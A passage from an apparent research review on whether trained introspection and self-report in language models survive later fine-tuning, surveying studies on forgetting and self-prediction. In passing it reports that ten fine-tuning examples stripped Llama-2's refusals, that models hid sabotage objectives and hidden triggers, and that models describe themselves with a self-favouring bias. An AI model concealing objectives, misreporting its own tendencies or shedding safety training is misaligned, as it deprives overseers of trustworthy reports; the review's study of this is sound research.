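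If near-random change does this much harm, the figure of 0.0005 makes it look safer than it is. One possible reason is that small changes accumulate. The random update in the example changes the output along u by 0.0005, but it also scatters about 0.03 units over all the other directions, and a model has hundreds of matrices. Another is that the remainder may only look random. Abro and Tahir compared the sizes of its directions with those of noise, but sizes alone don't show whether the directions matter to older abilities. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning also recovered about 76% of the lost scores, so almost any way of shrinking an update may help. Whatever the reason, damage this diffuse doesn't threaten small components in particular, since it nearly destroyed the ability to do school mathematics.

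### Opposition and neglect

What decides whether an update overlaps with a component? A training example gives the layer an input x and an error signal δ, which records how the loss would change if the layer's output changed. Gradient descent with learning rate η then adds −ηδxᵀ to the matrix, and the strength of the component changes by

−η(uᵀδ)(vᵀx).

The factor vᵀx is how strongly the example activates the component, and uᵀδ is positive if less output along u would reduce the loss. Both must be sizeable for the component to shrink, and their product must keep the same sign across examples, or the changes cancel.

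New data can weaken a trained behaviour in two ways. In opposition, the data contradict the behaviour, and both factors are sizeable. The harmful examples that undid Llama-2's refusals within six steps were of this kind. In neglect, the data never elicit the behaviour, so vᵀx stays near zero and the component changes only through side effects.

Self-report is mostly absent from ordinary task data, but so are chess, French grammar and most of what the model can do, so its absence alone is no reason to expect it to be lost first. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the model isn't asked whether its tendencies have changed, and training on the correct reply doesn't penalize accurate self-report.

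Trained introspection might be lost first if later training opposed it. For example, a developer could train a model to deny having any inner states, or to answer every question about itself with a stock description. A forum post, *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, argues that most existing training already does something similar. When a training prompt touches on introspection, the target answer is what the models behind the training text would have written, regardless of what the model being trained might observe about itself. The author worries that this teaches models never to introspect when asked. The author's evidence is that models cannot say how many tokens a sentence contains, though they probably represent the number, but one commenter doubts that they do. The author also expects some reinforcement learning to encourage introspection, because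 a model that notices it doesn't know an answer can avoid inventing one.

A small amount of opposing training data may be enough to do damage. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which ten examples train the Llama-2-7B chat model to take on a new identity, an "absolutely obedient agent". After ten passes over the examples, the share of harmful requests the model resisted fell from 100% to 0%. Customer-support logs could easily contain ten scripted replies to "Are you a robot?" or "Do you remember me?". Whether such replies would damage a trained self-report is an open question, but anyone calling a dataset neutral towards self-report should search it for them first.

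### A thin wrapper over older abilities

Several general explanations of why the effects of training disappear lead to different expectations for self-report. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's existing abilities intact and adds a thin layer on top, which they call a wrapper.

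They worked mainly with small networks and artificial tasks, so that they knew what each network could do. One network learned in pretraining to count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead, using strings in which "b" occurred exactly once more than "a". The network could get these right by counting "a" and adding one, and the evidence suggests that it did. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the network's ability to count "a" and disrupt its performance on "b".

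The team then tried something closer to ordinary language, using models that could write children's stories. They trained the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. With one method of removal, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps of retraining. A model whose pretraining had contained no twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. Relearning speed is evidence of what survives removal, because a model that relearns a skill faster than another model first learns it must have kept some of that skill.

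If trained self-report is a wrapper over whatever the model already represented about itself, it would be easy to remove and restore. But these experiments are weak evidence of how long a wrapper lasts when later training doesn't target it, because the retraining data exercised the old ability directly. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task can remove a safety wrapper, which they think happens when the new task uses the ability underneath. Many tasks use a model's willingness to follow instructions, which refusal training restrains. It is harder to think of a customer conversation that a model would handle better if it stopped describing itself accurately.

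The counting network also shows how a self-report could go wrong without the loss of the component that produces it. A network that counts "a" and adds one fails on strings that break the pattern, even if its weights have not changed. Similarly, a model might learn to describe its tendencies from an internal feature that merely accompanied them during training. If later training changed the tendencies but not the feature, the intact component would give an outdated report.

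### Reversion towards pretraining

*Beyond Safe Data* cites a theoretical result from *Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024). They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, and consider one trained on two datasets, one much larger than the other. When a small amount of a third dataset is added, the model fits both of the original datasets less well, and its fit to the smaller one worsens faster, in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

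In their model, the larger dataset can represent pretraining or the main goal of alignment, and the smaller one can represent alignment or a secondary goal. Suppose a company used 1,000,000 examples to train coding and 10,000 to train self-report. The fit to the self-reports would worsen about 100 times as fast as the fit to the coding examples. Unlike the wrapper account, this one predicts the order in which trained behaviors are lost, with self-report first wherever the developer used less data for it. But size here means the amount of training data, so a rank-one adapter trained on a million self-reports would count as large.

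The engineer's case doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions well. The theorem requires the third dataset to be much smaller than the other two, but six months of customer conversations would probably be larger than any self-report dataset. The theorem also treats the three datasets as a single pool, so it makes no difference which came last. Ji and colleagues still found a similar pattern in real models of several types and sizes. When they fine-tuned aligned models in the reverse direction, performance fell quickly and then levelled off near the pretrained behaviour. More thoroughly aligned models reverted faster, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If the same is true of self-report, more self-report training would not necessarily make it last.

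A model that reverted would probably still describe itself, but in the way pretraining text describes AI systems in general.

### Spurious forgetting

In the second half of their experiment with the obedient agent, Zheng and colleagues took the model whose resistance to harmful requests had fallen to 0% and trained it on ten refusals, again for ten passes. Its resistance rose to about 99%. Llama-2's original safety training had used far more than ten examples, so most of what it taught must have survived. The team call this spurious forgetting. They divide performance on a task into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task, and argue that sudden drops in performance are often losses of task alignment.

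To test this, they pretrained a network on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At many points during this training, they took a copy of the network, retrained it briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining half did not contain the answers to the test half, so a network that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. The copies scored nearly 100% during the first 150 steps and still scored 96% at the end.

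The team also found that the first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question-answering training had, and that the gradients of the two tasks pointed in opposite directions. The rank-one example depends on this kind of high overlap, which arose here between two tasks with the same format but no facts in common.

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) connects spurious forgetting with token depth, proposing that the disruption lies in the first few tokens of the answer. This would explain both the sudden drop and the easy recovery. Zheng's 10% figure is the accuracy of the first token. But the first token of an answer such as "May 28, 1952" carries part of the fact, while the first token of "I became slightly riskier" carries none, so first-token accuracy would be a poor measure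 of whether a self-report had survived.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* explains how training on new facts can hide old facts that don't appear in the new training data. In its simplified model, the network looks up each fact with an internal key, and all the keys have a component in common. Each training step on a new fact therefore activates the old keys slightly, and always with the same sign, so all the old representations shift together towards the new answers. The new answers then outrank the old ones, but the representations of the old facts still differ from one another. The permanent damage comes from a slower drift that differs for each fact.

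The shift can also reverse. In small networks, and in OLMo 2 1B when the new facts assigned random employers and cities to invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly returned without any retraining on them. Recall did not return when OLMo learned the manufacturers of real products. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common direction stayed useful and training never undid the shift. Training on customer conversations is more like the product case, since the replies share a tone and purpose that stay useful throughout. If the mechanism carries over, six months of such training could keep self-report hidden throughout while leaving it recoverable.

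This also suggests a reason, unrelated to size, that self-report might be lost before some other abilities. A question put to the model in a chat probably resembles a customer's message more than an unfinished computer program does, so the shift would affect self-report more than code completion. However, the shift mostly spared old facts whose answers came from the same pool as the new ones, and self-reports use the same conversational English as customer replies, so they might be spared too. This remains speculation because the researchers tested only factual recall, and only one pretrained language model.

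### The learning rate

All of these accounts leave out the training settings, which the company chooses. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools at different learning rates and batch sizes, then checked what it had forgotten. One run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than a more aggressive run, but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. When they trained the model on chemistry questions, choosing the settings purely by the chemistry score gained 2.2 points in chemistry and lost a further 7.1 elsewhere.

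They also looked for a warning sign in the weights and found none. Runs with catastrophic forgetting had not moved the weights noticeably further than other runs, by any of the norms they tried. This agrees with the rank-one example, where knowing the norm of an update is of little use without also knowing its overlap.

Their nine categories of older abilities included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Most of the losses were in tests that require the model to write an answer. These tests covered refusal and jailbreak resistance, as well as code, mathematics and following instructions. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense fell much less. Refusal therefore declined along with other abilities, and the format of the test had a large effect on what seemed to be lost. An experimenter who compared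 free-text self-reports with multiple-choice general knowledge might find that self-report declined first only because the model had to write it out.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught Spanish to small models that had learned English. Lower learning rates preserved more of the English, but the number of training steps needed rose in inverse proportion to the rate. Below a certain rate there was no further benefit. Replay, which mixes old material into the new training, nearly eliminated forgetting even at high rates, except in models with little spare capacity. In a separate experiment with mathematical text, models trained with LoRA adapters learned less and forgot more than models given ordinary fine-tuning, so keeping the later update low-rank does not guarantee that earlier learning survives.

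Part of the learning rate's effect may be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, higher rates deepened a temporary collapse in recall. A single measurement early in a run with a high learning rate could therefore make self-report look far more fragile than it would later in the same run or after training at a lower rate.

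## How models are trained to report on themselves

Continued fine-tuning could remove different things depending on what a model learned from self-report training. Researchers have trained models to predict their own answers, state how they weigh the factors in a choice, locate a disturbance in their activations, name a habit of theirs, and admit mistakes. A model may be able to answer correctly on some of these tasks without any self-knowledge.

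Training a model to report on itself requires correct answers about that model. No existing source has these answers, so researchers either run the model and record what it does, or plant a fact in the model and then ask it about that fact.

### Recording what the model does

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave a model a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence about a mountain, and recorded its continuation. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to suppose it had been given the same prompt, which they quoted, and to name the second character of the continuation it would write. If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They asked for a property of the continuation because a model could produce the continuation itself by simply ignoring the hypothetical. The model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

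Before fine-tuning, models were about as accurate as if they had always given the most common answer. Fine-tuning on 30,000 examples raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 32.6% to 49.4%. The test used new sets of prompts but asked about the same properties as the training.

To test for privileged access, the team also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B's answers, using as many examples as Llama had received about itself. GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly 48.5% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% to 36.6%), so the advantage doesn't come from one model being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

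The team suggest that the model simulates itself, with earlier layers working out what it would write and later layers extracting the requested property. This would explain why the training failed for longer answers, which a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers) cannot compose in full. When models were asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

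*Looking Inward* also includes a test close to the engineer's question about agreeing with confident customers. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer under pressure, such as when a user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Training made Llama's self-reports accurate here, but no more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions about Llama.

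*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also cautions that two models with different training data or learning biases may differ in how well they predict a third set of answers for reasons unrelated to introspection. Llama's best guess at how a sentence continues is simply what Llama writes, and GPT-4o's is likely to differ. If self-simulation is the mechanism, this difference explains most of Llama's advantage in predicting itself, which still counts as privileged access, but of a modest kind.

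### Planting a fact and asking about it

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth was buying a condo, and Thor a refrigerator. The options always differed on five attributes, and for each character the researchers drew five random weights wᵢ between −100 and 100. The character preferred whichever option had the higher total

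Σ wᵢoᵢ,

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, put on a common scale. If Macbeth's weight is 80 for high ceilings, −40 for floor space and zero for everything else, he takes a small condo with high ceilings over a large one with low ceilings. The 5,000 training examples contained only choices and never mentioned a weight.

The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which lacked the planted preferences, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result.

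All of this came before any training in self-report. That training used just 50 correct reports, covering half the characters, and it raised the correlations for the other half to .74 and .75. The highest correlation found for people reporting on their own choices is about .80. That so few examples were enough suggests that the training mostly drew out information the model already had from the first round of fine-tuning. On Ji and colleagues' account, the effects of training on such a small dataset would also fade quickly.

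Training on all 100 characters also improved reports about 100 new ones, from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. Nobody had planted preferences for the new characters, so the models chose by their ordinary notions of, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. This result is more useful, because developers want to know about tendencies they didn't plant, but it is also less secure. A model can't guess random weights from common sense, but these weights were not random, so another model with similar notions about cereal might have reported much the same numbers.

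Plunkett's team take no position on whether their models introspect. Fine-tuning the models on the choices may also have taught them to state matching weights without using any information about themselves when asked.

Researchers can also plant a temporary state in a model. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) starts from a problem with Lindsey's injected-vector test in small models. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift toward "yes" on such control questions correlated at 0.999 with the shift on the question about injected thoughts.

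Researchers showed a model ten sentences, added a vector to its activations during one of them, and asked which one. They knew the correct answer because they had chosen the sentence. Training on such examples raised Llama-1B's accuracy, averaged over many layers and injection strengths, from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Average accuracy rose less in larger models, from 14.4% to 34.7% at 3 billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% at 8 billion. Before training, Llama-1B scored only 15.4% at its best layer and strength, while both larger models scored 100% at theirs. For the larger models, training therefore widened the range of conditions in which an existing ability worked.

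The team also claim that the training transfers to a different task, in which the model says which of two sentences received the stronger injection. Llama-1B's average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing gives 50%, so this is weak evidence of a general ability. Its score at the best setting, however, rose from 49.9% to 100%. Other groups, including Rivera and Africa, whom Singh and colleagues cite, have also fine-tuned open models to detect injections.

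Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one adapter across these copies to make each one describe its own habit in the first person. Because the adapter has to produce a different description in each copy, it cannot succeed by memorising one. The team also tried to remove giveaways, for example by rewriting training answers that named the rule the model was supposed to follow.

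A round of DPO followed this supervised stage, using copies that the adapter had not seen. A second model scored the adapter's reports for accuracy from 1 to 10. The training favoured higher-scoring reports over lower-scoring ones, and the true description of each habit over descriptions of unrelated habits. Even without DPO, an adapter for Qwen3-14B had a 77.3% success rate at describing habits it had not been trained on, compared with less than 10% for models without the adapter.

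The method's weakness is that it produces false reports. When Shenoy's team attached the adapter to models without any of the planted habits, the models often described habits from the adapter's training set, so the adapter had partly learned what such reports usually sound like.

Finally, researchers can train models to make factual errors and then confess them, as Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did in *Spilling the Beans*. When interrogated after sabotage tasks, these models were more likely to confess hidden objectives, even when the prompt pressured them to conceal those objectives. The team describe the benefit as a greater propensity for honesty, which is a matter of expression rather than self-knowledge. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) takes a similar approach. Anyone who knows the relevant fact can spot a factual error, so learning to admit one requires no access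 to internal states, though admitting a hidden objective may.

| What the model reports | Source of the correct answers | What separates it from an outside guess |
|---|---|---|
| A property of its next answer (Binder and colleagues) | Its own recorded answers | Another model trained on the same answers does worse |
| Weights behind a choice (Plunkett and colleagues) | Random weights that generated the training choices | Models without the planted preferences cannot guess them |
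| The place of an injected vector (Hahami and colleagues) | The experimenters' choice of sentence | The text is identical wherever the vector goes |
| A planted habit (Shenoy and colleagues) | The habit chosen for each copy | One adapter must answer differently in each copy |
| A factual error (Li and colleagues) | Errors built into the training | Nothing, for the errors themselves |

### Self-description without training

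Betley and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiments on behavioural self-awareness, and Plunkett and colleagues borrowed their method. Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour, such as taking risks, but never named it. When asked, the models described themselves as risk-seeking with significant accuracy. Models that had learned to write insecure code produced statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

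Plunkett's team see two possible explanations. The models may have access to their new tendencies, or training on risky choices may also have taught them to call themselves risk-seeking. The second is plausible because text by and about risk-takers contains both risky choices and the word "risk". Only access would keep the models' reports accurate if later training changed their behaviour without changing the words they had learned to use for themselves.

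This untrained ability is also unreliable, which Shenoy and colleagues give as a reason for training an adapter. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examined models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Whether the models' self-descriptions matched their conduct depended on the subject of the fine-tuning data.

A model that lost the effects of introspection training would keep whatever ability to describe itself came from ordinary training. If later training removed everything that an adapter or 50 examples had added, Plunkett's models might still report their weights with a correlation of about .5.

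### Reports that need no access to internal states

Singh and colleagues examined experiments in which models seemed to read their own activations. In one, earlier researchers sorted short descriptions of everyday actions into two groups according to the activations each one produced. After seeing some examples of the grouping, the model sorted new descriptions better than chance. Singh's team trained a simple classifier on the words alone, before any layer of the network had processed them, and it did at least as well as the model. When the team replaced the groups with arbitrary ones unrelated to the text's meaning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to that of always naming the larger group.

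They found the same in an experiment on conflicts between what a model remembers and a false claim in its prompt. The model had to rate how strongly it held the remembered belief, on a three-level scale derived from its activations. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 0.50, compared with the published score of 0.46 for Llama-3-70B. Some property of the names, perhaps how common they are, was therefore enough to match the model's score.

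Injection tests avoid this objection because the vector leaves no trace in the text. But the vector also makes the model's state unusual, and a model might report only that something is unusual. Singh's team added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often reported an injection in these trials too. They still couldn't tell injection from manipulation by text when they were given a separate option for the latter.

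None of these models had been trained for the task. Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models because fine-tuning may supply a mechanism that works for only one task, and they expect that models could learn to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. They accept that the self-prediction results in *Looking Inward* involve privileged access, and they credit *Self-Interpretability* with strong controls against guessing from the input. But their criticism applies to the ten-sentence test, where the sentence with the injection is also the odd one out. Detecting odd states would not count as introspection by their definition, but it would still depend on the model's internals, so further training could destroy the ability.

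### Descriptions of AI assistants in general

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), poses a harder challenge. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pressure, lying and misusing tools. Each evaluation had many conditions. In the pressure evaluation, the conditions were academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates.

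Given only a description of the situation, models predicted their own behaviour with an average correlation of 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do on the same questions, they gave answers that correlated with their own behaviour at 0.28. The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. Each model's answers about itself also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

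These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to know. The researchers estimated the share of behaviour that is specific to a model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is about 0.56. It was only 0.04 for a test of which academic subjects models find hard. In some tests of conduct with tools it reached about 0.97, so models had a great deal to know about themselves and did not report it.

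Models' predictions about themselves did differ in one respect from their predictions about AI agents in general. They were 15 percentage points lower on evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Frontier models showed no clear advantage over smaller models, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small one. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have learned a theory of AI assistants from text about such assistants and repeat it in the first person with a bias in their own favor.

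### Whether fine-tuning can install self-knowledge

Those models had no special training in self-report, so in an appendix to *Strangers to Themselves*, the researchers tested whether training would help. They fine-tuned four open models on their own measured behaviour, using a tendency that varies from model to model. This was how much more readily a model endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to say how many of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes".

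All four models became good at predicting this tendency on new topics, with correlations of at least 0.71, compared with −0.17 to 0.76 before training. Training also changed the tendency itself. The authors say that Llama-3.3-70B, which changed most, ended up partly describing its old behaviour. The correlations in their table don't clearly support this because, as labelled, the trained Llama's predictions match its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74).

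The training did little for other kinds of self-report. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.218. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, by 0.126, so more than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge came from Llama becoming a more typical model. After subtracting this effect, all four models kept some gain on this test, but none improved consistently on the others.

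Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward* with 30,000 examples. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and a Qwen3 model's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between Llama's descriptions of its general tendencies and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Binder and colleagues had already found that their training did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, except for one that closely resembled the training task.

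Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that this happens because only one of the two kinds of fact is available within a single forward pass. What a model is about to write is present in its activations while it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. How often the model gives in across hundreds of conversations isn't present in any one forward pass. Training can teach the model that number, but only in the way it might learn the population of France.

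The results with planted facts do not fit this well. The weight that a model gives to ceiling height is a tendency across many choices, yet Plunkett and colleagues' training on 50 characters improved reports about 50 others. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter described habits that were not in its training data. Perhaps planted tendencies are unusually easy to report because a narrow round of fine-tuning leaves a strong, recent mark on the model, while its ordinary tendencies come from all the text it was trained on. If so, the successes cover the easier case. The engineer's case is somewhere in between, because the training on six months of customer conversations is recent but not aimed at a single habit.

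### What later training could remove

Self-report training can teach a model at least three different things, and continued fine-tuning would affect each differently. The model may learn what AI assistants are generally like and state this as a self-report. That is ordinary knowledge, and fine-tuning on customer conversations would be no more likely to erase it than anything else the model knows. The model may also learn facts about its own past behaviour, which could last just as well but would become outdated once the behaviour changed. Finally, training may make the model's answers depend on its present state. Only this dependence would be introspection, so only in this case could fine-tuning cause a loss of introspection.

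The three can also coexist, and what people call introspection may be several abilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that two of the abilities it tested in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were most sensitive to changes at the same layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Another ability, recognising when someone else had written words into the model's answer, depended most on a different, earlier layer. Further training might damage one ability without affecting another.

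This makes R, the share of a trained gain that remains after later training, harder to interpret. Suppose self-report training teaches a model to call itself cautious, as most assistants are, and its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%. Later training makes the model bolder, but it still calls itself cautious, which is now right only 50% of the time. R falls to 0.5, even though the model never had any introspection. R can also rise without any improvement in introspection if later training makes a model more typical, as it did with Llama, because stock answers then become more accurate.

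It would be better to track how much more accurately a model predicts its own answers than another model can predict them. For Llama in *Looking Inward*, this gap was 16.7 points (48.5% versus 31.8%). If both scores fell equally after further training, the model would only have become harder to predict, but a shrinking gap would be a sign that it was losing its ability to introspect. The other model would have to be retrained on the changed model's answers each time, since otherwise the gap could widen only because its training data was out of date.

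## How small the trained part of self-report is

Step 3 of the argument is that self-report training makes the same kind of small change as safety training. There is good evidence that a small change to the weights can be enough to improve self-report. Researchers have shrunk the trained component to one direction in one layer, and models with it still described themselves better than models without it. But a component can be small because the rest of the model performs most of the computation for self-report, in which case losing the component would destroy less than the argument requires.

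### One direction in one layer

Shenoy and colleagues tested how small they could make their adapter. The full version for Qwen3-14B had rank 16 and covered every layer. They compared it with a rank-one adapter in a single layer and with a single trained vector, added to the activations at layer 20 for every input. They trained all three on six categories of planted habits and tested them on eight.

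The rank-one adapter reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. The vector raised the rate of correct self-descriptions to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. The rate without an adapter was below 10% in another of the team's experiments with this model, so if it was similar here, the vector raised it to only about 24% at most. The rank-one adapter may do better than the vector because it can add more of its direction at some tokens than at others.

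The vector is the same in every copy of the model, but a correct description has to differ from copy to copy. The vector can't contain the fact that one copy brings up tidal pools and another downplays fire risks, so this information must come from the copies themselves, unless the reports are correct by chance. A vector that made every copy report some habit would sometimes produce a match, and scoring each report against a different copy's habit would show how often.

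Shenoy's team looked for the information directly using the logit lens. A model's final step turns activations into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to activations from earlier layers, which shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. The team examined one habit, adding a warning about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. Without the adapter, words related to the habit scored highly in some middle layers, but their scores fell before the last layers. With a rank-one adapter, the scores stayed high enough for the words to appear in the answer. This fits the idea that the adapter helps information already in the model reach the output, but one habit is weak evidence, and the same measurement on a copy without the habit would make it more convincing.

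The adapter needed few examples but a wide variety of them. Cutting the number of examples per copy from 100 to 12 lowered the rate of correct descriptions by only 6%. But adapters trained on a single category of habit described only 20.5% of new habits correctly, compared with 64.4% for adapters trained on seven. The adapter seems to learn something about what counts as a habit worth reporting. If it only switched on a finished ability, one category should have been nearly enough.

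Guo and colleagues found a case in which a small adapter was not enough. They trained models to explain their answers to multiple-choice questions that came with hints. After full fine-tuning, the explanations fitted the changed model better than they fitted the snapshot used for the training. They then tried adapters with ranks from 32 to 256. (For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, these would have 1.6% to 12.5% as many numbers as the matrix.) The model's behaviour drifted at every rank, but only the higher-rank adapters produced explanations that fitted the changed model better. Less drift therefore can't fully explain why the smaller adapters failed.

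The engineer needs this ability to keep up with a change. A rank-one adapter may be enough to make a model state a habit, while tracking later changes may take a larger component. The two experiments differ too much to settle this, but Guo's result is a reason not to assume that trained introspection in general is as small as the smallest adapter that worked.

### Training the behaviour instead of the report

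Behavioural self-awareness seems to need just as little. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley's experiments with small adapters. They fine-tuned one model to make risky economic choices, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it manipulates a user into saying a particular word, "ring" or "spring", without saying the word itself. They then asked the models about these tendencies and recorded the share of correct answers.

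| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-one adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter's outputs | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-one figures are for the best layer in each task, so they somewhat overstate the small adapter's performance. Even so, a single direction did about as well as the larger adapter on two tasks and not much worse on the third.

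The adapter's rank here shows how small a change is enough to make a model behave in a certain way. It does not measure the size of a reporting skill, because nobody trained the model to report, and the reports came as a side effect. In Shenoy's experiments, by contrast, each copy already had the behaviour, and the adapter added only the reporting.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests how the report can follow. The team used rank-64 adapters to train Gemma 3 12B to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices. They then examined what the best single-layer adapter added to the activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The additions pointed along almost the same line at nearly every token, so the adapter effectively used one direction, though its rank allowed 64.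 When the team applied the logit lens to the direction for safe choices, the highest-scoring words included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions".

Wang's team propose that the model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in many tasks. They suggest that fine-tuning learns a concept's direction and pushes every activation along it, which changes both the model's choices and its answers about risk. If so, a model that answers "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety may do so only because fine-tuning has strengthened its concept of risk. Asking the same model what its neighbour prefers would be a useful check.

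A second experiment shows that a model can learn a behavior without learning to report it. Wang's team trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples, but they were worse than the original model at reporting that they had such a trigger.

Bozoukov and colleagues also compared the directions for risky choices and insecure code within one model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarities were 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01 for directions found by the same method, and ranged from −0.27 to 0.19 for directions found by different methods. They conclude that self-awareness has a separate representation in each domain.

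The low similarity only weakly supports that conclusion, because different vectors can evidently do the same job. When Wang's team trained vectors for the same task five times with different random seeds, the vectors also had low similarity to one another. Bozoukov's team also removed from each risk vector the part that lay along an insecure-code vector, and found that it still worked. But at a similarity of −0.27, this removal leaves √(1 − 0.27²), or 96%, of the vector's length, so the vector was almost certain to keep working.

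When the vectors were swapped between tasks, risk vectors produced correct reports about insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time, and insecure-code vectors produced correct reports about risk about 11% of the time. This is expected if each vector strengthens a particular concept, since a risk vector would not carry information about software security. But it is evidence against a single general self-report direction that further training could erase.

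If one direction produces both the risk-taking and the statement "I take risks", training that weakens the direction should weaken both. The model would stop calling itself a risk-taker as it stopped being one, so its self-report would remain accurate. If a separately trained component produces the report, training could weaken the report without changing the behaviour, or change the behaviour without updating the report.

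### A circuit that preference training builds

The most detailed study of a self-report mechanism is *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which uses Lindsey's test of whether a model can detect an injected concept. The researchers injected 500 concepts, such as bread and justice, mostly into Gemma3-27B. The base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so its reports did not distinguish between the two. The chat version detected about 38% of injections with no false alarms.

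To find out which part of training makes the difference, the team further trained OLMo-3.1-32B after its supervised stage in several ways, using the same 5,000 preference pairs each time. The scores below are the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A negative score means the model reported injections more often when there were none than when there were some.

| Further training | Score (percentage points) |
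|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy of the model | +12.8 |
| DPO with better and worse answers randomly mixed up | +0.6 |
| DPO with better and worse answers reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised training on the better answers | −13.5 |

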